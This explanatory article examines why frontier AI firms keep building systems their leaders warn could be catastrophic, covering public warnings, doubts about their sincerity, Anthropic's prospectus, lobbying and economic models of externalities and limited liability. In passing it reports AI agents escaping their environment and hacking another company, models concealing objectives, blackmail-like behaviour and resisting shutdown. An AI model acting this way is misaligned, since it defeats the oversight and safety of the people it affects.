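# Commercial incentives and the development of technologies their creators warn against

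## Who has warned about the technology they are building

Some companies develop and sell technologies that their own founders, executives or researchers say could cause great harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the clearest example today. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have built far more powerful systems since. Commercial incentives, meaning the rewards and penalties that markets attach to a company's choices, may explain why these companies build what their leaders warn about. Alternatively, the leaders may not mean what they say, or they may think that building the technology themselves is safer than leaving it to someone else.

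### Frontier AI companies and the harm they describe

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

Engineers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a program containing a vast number of adjustable numbers, run data through it, measure how far the output falls from the target, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the result as "grown more than designed". Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are so many steps that only big clusters of specialised chips can complete them in a reasonable time. Pachocki adds that models have become more intelligent over the years as companies moved them to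 larger computers, and that even the clever new methods have tended to come from people with access to a lot of computing power.

Developing AI is expensive, and OpenAI's founders did not foresee how expensive it would become. In December 2015 the company's backers committed $1 billion and expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of it over the next few years (OpenAI, 2015). By 2019, when it created a profit-making arm, OpenAI was planning to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers.

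Engineers train an AI model rather than specifying its behaviour, so they cannot tell directly what it will do. Alignment, as distinct from capability, is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Intentions are hard to convey through targets even among people. If a call centre rewards staff for short calls, some will start hanging up on awkward customers, which meets the target but defeats its purpose. Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment, his long-term concern, is whether it keeps to sound principles when its instructions conflict, when the situation is unlike anything in its training, or when it believes no human is watching.

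These leaders warn of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or extinction. A plane crash is terrible but not a catastrophe in this sense, because investigators can study the wreck and the airline can fix the fault before more people fly. After a catastrophe, there might be nobody able to correct the mistake.

### What counts as a creator's warning

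A creator's warning is one that a founder, executive or researcher gives about their own firm's product, before or during its development. An outside critic's warning is a different kind of evidence. US Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to force a pause in AI development by law, but he does not develop AI himself. A chief executive who gives the same warning has seen systems that the public has not, could halt the firm's work immediately, and stands to make a great deal of money by continuing.

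Some cases only partly fit the definition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. He had helped create the technology he was warning about, but he gave up his job first, so his example is little evidence of how a company behaves when its leader fears the technology. Musk is an odder case. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI models, which other people were building at the time, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

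### From 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman warned about AI before he ran an AI company. In February 2015, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He also thought a machine pursuing an unrelated goal might wipe out humans without malice, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria harm.

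At a conference in June 2015, Sam Altman predicted that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). The remark sounds like a joke, but he seemed serious when he said in the same interview that in President Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to research on AI safety.

Six months later Altman and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The founding announcement repeated the worry in milder words, saying it was "hard to imagine" how much human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it wrongly. It also said the founders wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In this first case, as in the later ones, a leader describes the danger, then starts or continues building the technology, and gives the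 danger as part of the reason.

In 2023, leaders of competing AI companies signed a joint warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signers and noted that many were "furiously racing" to build the technology faster than their competitors. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that some industry leaders had previously voiced such concerns only in private.

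Firms are racing when arriving first brings a reward, so that each gains from speed. A crowd outside a shop with ten half-price televisions faces the same incentive. Everyone would be safer if they all walked in, but anyone who walks while the others run goes home without a television.

None of the three companies stopped work after the May 2023 statement. Around that time, a research project at OpenAI produced the first results to convince its staff that they could scale up "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. Pachocki recalls that he and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves, and "wondering how to alert people". OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Amodei saw no contradiction in signing the statement and continuing the work. In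 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave.

By the summer of 2026, he and others had changed their minds about timing. AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, and OpenAI's own agents, programs that carry out tasks unsupervised, had escaped their intended environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, arguing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic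 both backed the petition. Altman said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved in the break-in.

"Pacing", the term in the petition's title, means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Critics and supporters both tend to read it as "stop", but Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Early September brought the warnings and the products within days of each other:

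- On Thursday, 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.
- On Sunday, 6 September, Pachocki published his essay. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. The same day OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It also reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, a figure that Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, set beside the essay.
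- On Tuesday, 8 September, OpenAI revealed that a still stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

In his essay, Pachocki calls the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd". He also explains that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He openly acknowledges that this differs from what he recommends for the research community as a whole, for which he does not think a great acceleration is the right choice.

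The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that same Tuesday over what he saw as a race between the two companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, posted in support of him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability.

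*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reconstructs how, within nine hours on 12 September, four AI leaders publicly supported limiting the pace of AI development. At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay proposing outside checks and coordinated limits on speed. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

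Agreement was wide across the industry but not universal. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued in July against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions and was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

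The companies' conduct since then does not settle the matter. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training at the start of September. Yet on 5 November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. At the end of November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, citing safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data, so delaying it pushes back every later stage. That is a real disadvantage if rivals keep working. But the delay is one of weeks or months, Anthropic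 set its length, and it came in a year when the company's development had sped up.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about this record tend to conflate whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the firm's incentives would let it act on that belief.

Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is a separate question from whether Altman or Amodei believes what he says about it, and the two require different evidence. Altman's motives have no bearing on how dangerous the technology is, and a warning issued for publicity can still be correct. The evidence for a leader's sincerity is what he says in private, what he gives up, and whether his account stays the same when it works against his interests. A leader can also be sincere and wrong about the danger, in which case his company would face the same pressure to keep going as it would if he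 were right.

A leader who sincerely warns about a technology may still keep building it if the company would lose its investors, staff or position by stopping. Continued development therefore doesn't show that the warning was insincere, though much of the public argument, including Sacks's dare, depends on that inference. Even if Amodei is sincere, that alone doesn't show that Anthropic will stop when it should.

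Commercial incentives can make it hard for a firm to act on its own warning. One reason is that much of the harm may be an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the firm. If an AI model caused a catastrophe, most of the people it hurt would own no shares in the company that trained it, whereas the revenue from releasing the model goes to the company. Another reason is competition, since a firm that slows down by itself may let a rival take the lead without reducing the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarised the industry's view in July as "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

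ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points out that the leading AI companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. It lists obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that week that the company did not need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from the antitrust laws that limit agreements between competitors, before addressing safety. If he is right, the companies could remove part of the obstacle on their own. How large a part depends on how much a firm would lose by acting first.

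## Whether the warnings are sincere

People who doubt the warnings usually suspect one of two motives. AI leaders may be promoting their products, since a technology dangerous enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. Or they may want governments to pass rules that keep rivals out. Alternatively, they may believe what they say. One person can have all three motives, but each gives reason to expect different audiences for the warnings and different behavior when a warning costs the speaker money.

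### The case for promotion and the case for capture

Warning that a technology is dangerous can also advertise its power. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and helps spread them. A Vice podcast about AI doom, with Vinsel as a guest, introduced the idea by saying that these technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors. Doctorow means the claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things, and critics who are terrified of the ray have accepted that claim.

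If the warnings are promotion, executives should direct them mainly at the people who buy their products and shares, and should drop them once they start putting buyers off. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, the company had suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Neither condition was close to being met, so Anthropic gave up little by making the suggestion.

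*Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) treats the apocalyptic talk as misdirection. Barrett complains that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei describe an existential threat as though they were bystanders and preventing it were somebody else's job. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026) raises a related suspicion, that executives may have called for a slowdown in September to limit the damage to their companies. On its account, the models behind the summer's break-ins look more like faulty products of failed training than machines that had become too clever, and calling them frighteningly capable is more flattering than admitting they were badly trained.

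In mid-September, Doctorow (2026) made the case for capture in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*. He argued that the biggest AI companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models. Because they cannot make it expensive for customers to leave, he argued, they would like to get rid of the competition instead. On this reasoning, if customers can move to whichever model is best this month, every company has to keep paying for a better one, and a moratorium would let them all stop without any of them losing its place.

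The argument's weak point is its premise about losses, at least for Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A company with positive cash flow is less likely to need rescue, but it may still like a freeze, because a freeze protects whoever is ahead. A company that wants regulatory capture would therefore ask for rules that burden newcomers and resist rules that bind itself. The companies' lobbying offers some evidence on both points.

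### What the leaders said before they had anything to sell

The fear predates the companies. Altman published his warning about superhuman machines in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, when he had no AI model to advertise. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that researchers with no corporate incentives were warning about smarter-than-human AI years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares were among them. They recall telling Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI models ever larger. Yudkowsky and Soares are committed opponents of the whole enterprise, but their recollections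 do not flatter the AI leaders. These accounts suggest that the founders heard the argument early, took part of it seriously, and rejected the part about not building the technology.

There is also evidence from inside the companies. The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023 and found that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations there. In a passage that Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Roose compares himself to a food writer at a fashionable restaurant whose kitchen staff want to talk only about food poisoning. Staff can perform for a visiting reporter, but it is harder to explain Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a performance for the company's benefit, since he left weeks before the share sale and accused his employer of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic replied by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow down,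 according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who had backed Coxon, stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence, which would be an odd way to promote the current models.

If talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of other large technology firms should have joined in. Mostly they have done the opposite:

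- Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped".
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in the same year and said he had never worried about it.
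- Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Two years before that, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he had invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

Zuckerberg's reported worry about regulation suggests that at least one well-informed executive expected doom talk to hurt his company. But the comparison is less decisive than it seems. Amazon and Microsoft had huge businesses that a scare could only hurt, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were young firms that needed investors, recruits and attention, which a frightening story might help them get. There is also a selection effect, because people who already thought AI might be the most important and dangerous invention in history were more likely to leave good jobs and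 found companies to build it.

### Whether the warnings softened as the stakes rose

Sam Altman's public warnings about AI softened for a while. When he testified to Congress in May 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page notes that he left out the threat to human survival he had described in 2015. He signed the statement on extinction risk from AI later that month, but by November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, the only drawback he named was upheaval in the job market. In September 2026, after his company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he called for the industry to pace itself.

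Altman's record is hard to reconcile with either the theory that he used warnings of extinction to win protective rules or the theory that he sincerely feared it throughout. He did not mention extinction to Congress, where someone using it to win such rules surely would have. He also left it out of his 2024 essay on AI's future, which he surely would not have done if he had believed since 2015 that AI might kill everyone. He may have changed his mind twice. He may also have warned people while OpenAI needed idealistic recruits and reassured them once it needed customers. His words alone cannot show which of these happened.

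Amodei's emphasis has shifted too, but his warnings became more urgent as Anthropic's value rose towards the $965 billion it reached by June 2026. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how well things could go, partly to shake off his reputation as a doomer. In January 2026 he followed it with *The Adolescence of Technology*, nearly 20,000 words on dangers from mass unemployment to bioterrorism. The Irish Times (2026) quoted his view that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. The essay's tone was still controlled, and he warned in it against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks.

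Public fear of AI also hurts AI companies commercially in a way it did not in 2015. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the range is only a rough guide. In the weeks before Anthropic published its share-sale documents, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company would tell investors that public hostility to AI and its data centres was a key risk. An executive who frightens the public for publicity now makes it harder for the company to get permission for new data centres.

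### What Anthropic told its investors

A company takes little legal risk when it makes statements that nobody can sue over. In September The State of AI, a small industry site, called existential risk "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to have talked about over the previous five years. A company takes more legal risk with a prospectus, the document it files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits something important, and directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable.

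Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The first page gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and directs readers to a list of risk factors that begins on page 26. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the list, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent section of Meta's filing. The list makes up about 30% of Anthropic's prospectus.

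The word count of Anthropic's risk factors is weak evidence of how afraid anyone at the company is. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose machines are not expected to threaten human survival, used 50,400 words for its own. Investors sue companies for hiding risks but hardly ever for warning too much, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, mentions staff who might leave, computing power that might run short, and a handful of customers who account for a large share of revenue.

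ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence that made headlines, in which Anthropic reports that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators and others, that advanced AI without suitable safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic does not say there whether it shares the concern or how likely it thinks the outcome is. Its people have been much less guarded elsewhere. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

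Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, noticed the same thing. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". In his reading, it plays down the danger "quite a lot", and also plays down how much it would pay for safety. If he is right, the filing counts against the simple theory that the warnings are promotion, because Anthropic played down the danger when it had investors' close attention.

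A subtler version of the theory that the warnings are marketing is still plausible. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. A reputation for care is worth more when customers believe the product could be dangerous, just as Volvo's reputation for safety depended on people knowing that cars crash.

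The specific admissions tell investors more than the headline sentence does, because later events can prove them wrong:

- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", Nolan reports.
- AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, and some have tried to resist being shut down. Four Anthropic models broke into real outside systems during security tests, though the company says it found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond their tasks. Mills describes both disclosures.
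- The returns on safety spending are unclear, while staying competitive means releasing new models continually. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported this from a draft in September.

None of these would appear in an advertisement. They also match what Anthropic's leaders say in public about models becoming harder to supervise, which is some evidence that the warnings were not invented for a public audience. They fall well short of showing that the directors expect a catastrophe.

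Risk factors in a prospectus conventionally present every harm as a problem for shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights a passage about flaws in one Claude model spreading into the next and compounding in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic concludes that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected". *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company counts rogue agents, lost jobs and catastrophe only as potential costs to Anthropic. Because a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to their investment, this framing is weak evidence about anyone's private beliefs.

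One item in the list is stronger evidence against the promotion theory. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning to investors that its own public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". By continuing to issue such statements, the company creates evidence that future plaintiffs could use. If someone used a Claude model to help make a biological weapon, for example, the victims' lawyers could read Amodei's essays to the jury to show that the company had foreseen the harm and sold the product anyway.

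Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that the price rose 17% on the first day. Even investors who fully believed the warning had reason to buy, because extinction would kill the shareholders of every company and choosing a different stock would not protect them. The strong demand therefore doesn't show that buyers thought the warning was a bluff. A warning about losing a big customer could easily do more harm to the share price.

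### What the companies ask of governments

Lobbying costs money and has consequences, so it should be better evidence of sincerity than essays are. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and of Google's AI laboratory signed the extinction statement. The next year Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to impose binding safety duties on AI developers in the United States, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores told followers that technology companies have "a long history" of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the reverse, Axios reported. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

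OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments have not yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded that the company did not have such a policy yet and added that other companies didn't either. A promise to write a voluntary policy is a poor substitute for a mandatory audit. Still, someone can fear AI and think a particular state bill is badly drafted. One way to judge whether such an objection is sincere is to check whether the objector has proposed a better draft.

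In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them. The proposal would cover models capable of posing catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds aimed at very large developers. A company trying to crush start-ups would have set those thresholds much lower. A large company that helps write the rules still benefits, since it will find them easier to follow than its rivals will, but the obligations would apply to Anthropic first.

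*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises critics' case that Anthropic lobbied against independent agencies, whistleblower protections, and enforcement before any harm has occurred, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. The critics also accuse Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE bill would hurt small companies. If the charge about agencies is accurate, either Anthropic had changed its mind by June 2026 or its lobbying does not match its published policy.

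Asking for rules is also easier when the government is unlikely to grant them. President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. People could therefore endorse a common limit that month, whether sincerely or opportunistically, without much fear of having to obey one soon.

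Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is better evidence of conviction, because it has harmed the company. Nolan recounts that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the president said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Courts have split over the designation. The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue and political favour for a principle they have announced, but it does not prove that they fear human extinction, because it concerned misuse by a government.

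### What would follow if the leaders mean it

On balance, the evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere, more clearly for Anthropic's leaders and staff than for Altman, whose emphasis has shifted with his audience and his company's needs. Promotion and self-interest probably affect how, when and to whom the leaders speak, but they don't explain well why the warnings began before the companies existed, or why Anthropic kept issuing warnings after doing so had become a legal and political burden.

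If Amodei is sincere, people outside the company have more reason to listen when he reports that models are getting harder to monitor, since he has seen more of them than almost anyone else. They also have some reason to expect that he would obey a rule if a government imposed it on every AI company. They have much less reason to accept his remedy, which is that careful people should build AI, because someone who has spent years building an AI company is likely to find that persuasive and can honestly believe it. The belief also helps him hire researchers who share his fears and win customers who want a careful supplier.

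## Why a firm's risk calculation differs from society's

A company whose leaders sincerely fear their product can still release a version that is good for the company and bad for everyone else, even if it has no rivals to overtake it and its managers know exactly how dangerous the release is. This can happen because much of the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the company. When a new model makes hacking easier, for example, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that most of the cost falls on the people who get hacked.

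### A worked example

Call the firm's gain from launching G, the chance that the launch causes a catastrophe p, and the whole harm from that catastrophe L. Call the firm's assets A, meaning everything it has to lose. When L is larger than A, a firm that cares only about money launches if

G > p × A

Society as a whole, the firm included, comes out ahead only if

G + C > p × L

where C is what customers gain beyond the price they pay. A hospital that pays $1 million for an AI model and saves $5 million with it is $4 million better off, and none of that $4 million appears in the developer's profit.

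The numbers that follow are invented. A firm worth $1 trillion expects to make $10 billion from a new model, which has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The firm's expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so it launches. The expected harm to everyone is $50 billion. Whether the launch is a mistake for society depends on how much customers gain:

| | The firm | Society, if customers gain nothing | Society, if customers gain $30 billion | Society, if customers gain $60 billion |
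|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $10 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | $70 billion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Balance | +$9 billion | −$40 billion | −$10 billion | +$20 billion |
| Highest risk worth taking | 1% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.14% |

If customers gain $60 billion, the firm is right to launch, but it never did the calculation that justifies launching. It would also have launched at a risk of 0.5%, which would have been a very bad deal for everyone else. The firm's risk limit would match society's, at 1%, only if customers gained $490 billion.

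Customer benefits do even less to justify a missing safeguard. Suppose $5 billion of extra testing would halve the risk. The firm would skip the testing because it would reduce the firm's expected loss by only $0.5 billion, even though it would reduce the expected harm to everyone by $25 billion. Customers get the product either way, so their gains don't affect whether the testing is worthwhile.

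A risk of 0.1% is low beside many experts' estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Those estimates cover the whole world over several years, and some biases may have inflated them. If a single launch carried a 5% risk, the hypothetical firm would expect to lose $50 billion and would hold back out of self-interest. The firm's interests conflict most with society's when each launch adds a small chance of enormous harm.

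*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches the same result in a fuller economic model, where a single developer can release an AI model to everybody or test it on a limited group first. Without regulation, the developer makes the wrong choice for society because it does not fully count the harm to people other than its customers. The paper also assumes that developers are more optimistic than the public about the risks, which makes their choice worse for society.

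*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that use AI and risk security breaches. In the model, a company can limit its use of AI to avoid its own losses and still use more than is best for society, because outsiders bear part of the damage. A limited release is therefore evidence that a company sees a risk, but it doesn't show that the company has considered the full risk.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which investors can build too little AI capacity as well as too much. Companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. The more they divert, the likelier a loss that hits everyone. Each investor takes that risk as given, so in an economy with one industry, investors can build too much. With two industries, Pinter finds a numerical example in which they build too little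 in one of them. More AI in device-making makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which gives the software companies' agents more reason to do useful work instead of diverting capacity. The underbuilding disappears if customers can easily swap one product for the other. The example shows that less AI is not automatically safer, but it depends on chosen numbers, and Pinter does not present it as a description of today's AI industry.

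### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

The firm's loss is capped because it cannot pay out more than it has and because the law protects its shareholders. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they invested, but the company's victims and creditors cannot normally claim the shareholders' homes or savings. The rule is useful, since few people would buy shares in an airline if they could lose their house over one crash. It also means that the hypothetical firm's shareholders lose the same amount whether the firm causes $1 trillion or $50 trillion of harm.

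Lawyers call somebody who cannot pay a court's award in full "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that somebody with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000. His corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

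In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x) × L, where L is the harm an accident would cause. A firm that must pay for any accident it causes, and cares only about average returns, instead minimises x + p(x) × A, because it can lose no more than its assets, A. It spends on safety until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. If its assets are worth a fiftieth of the harm, as in the invented example, another dollar at that point would still reduce the expected harm to society by $50.

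The shortfall in care is smaller where a company has to pay for harm only if it was negligent. Taking proper care then frees it from liability altogether, which is a stronger incentive than slightly better odds of not having to pay. But a court has to decide what proper care was, and that is hard for AI when the people building it say they have not solved alignment. Under negligence law, a company that takes proper care also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so even a very rich company may take on too much dangerous activity.

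Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thought insurers could feasibly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He thought it plausible that many of the start-ups could not, but he was writing when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, roughly a sixteenth of its value in June 2026. A $20 billion accident is now a much smaller threat to the largest start-ups. A $50 trillion catastrophe would still bankrupt any company. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed requirements to hold minimum assets or buy insurance, but these could cover only a tiny fraction of such a loss.

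Trout doubts that the cap on losses is the main thing distorting AI companies' decisions. In the standard model, a company cares only about the money it has now, not about future profits or anything people want besides money. Trout asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and his gut feeling is that they wouldn't. Though only an intuition, this is a fair reason not to expect the model to predict what a particular founder will do.

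### DuPont and PFOA

A company may never have to pay for the harm it does, even if it could afford to. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates injurers who lack the money to pay from injurers who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers had lumped together. A company also benefits when payment is delayed, because a dollar due in thirty years costs it far less than a dollar due today.

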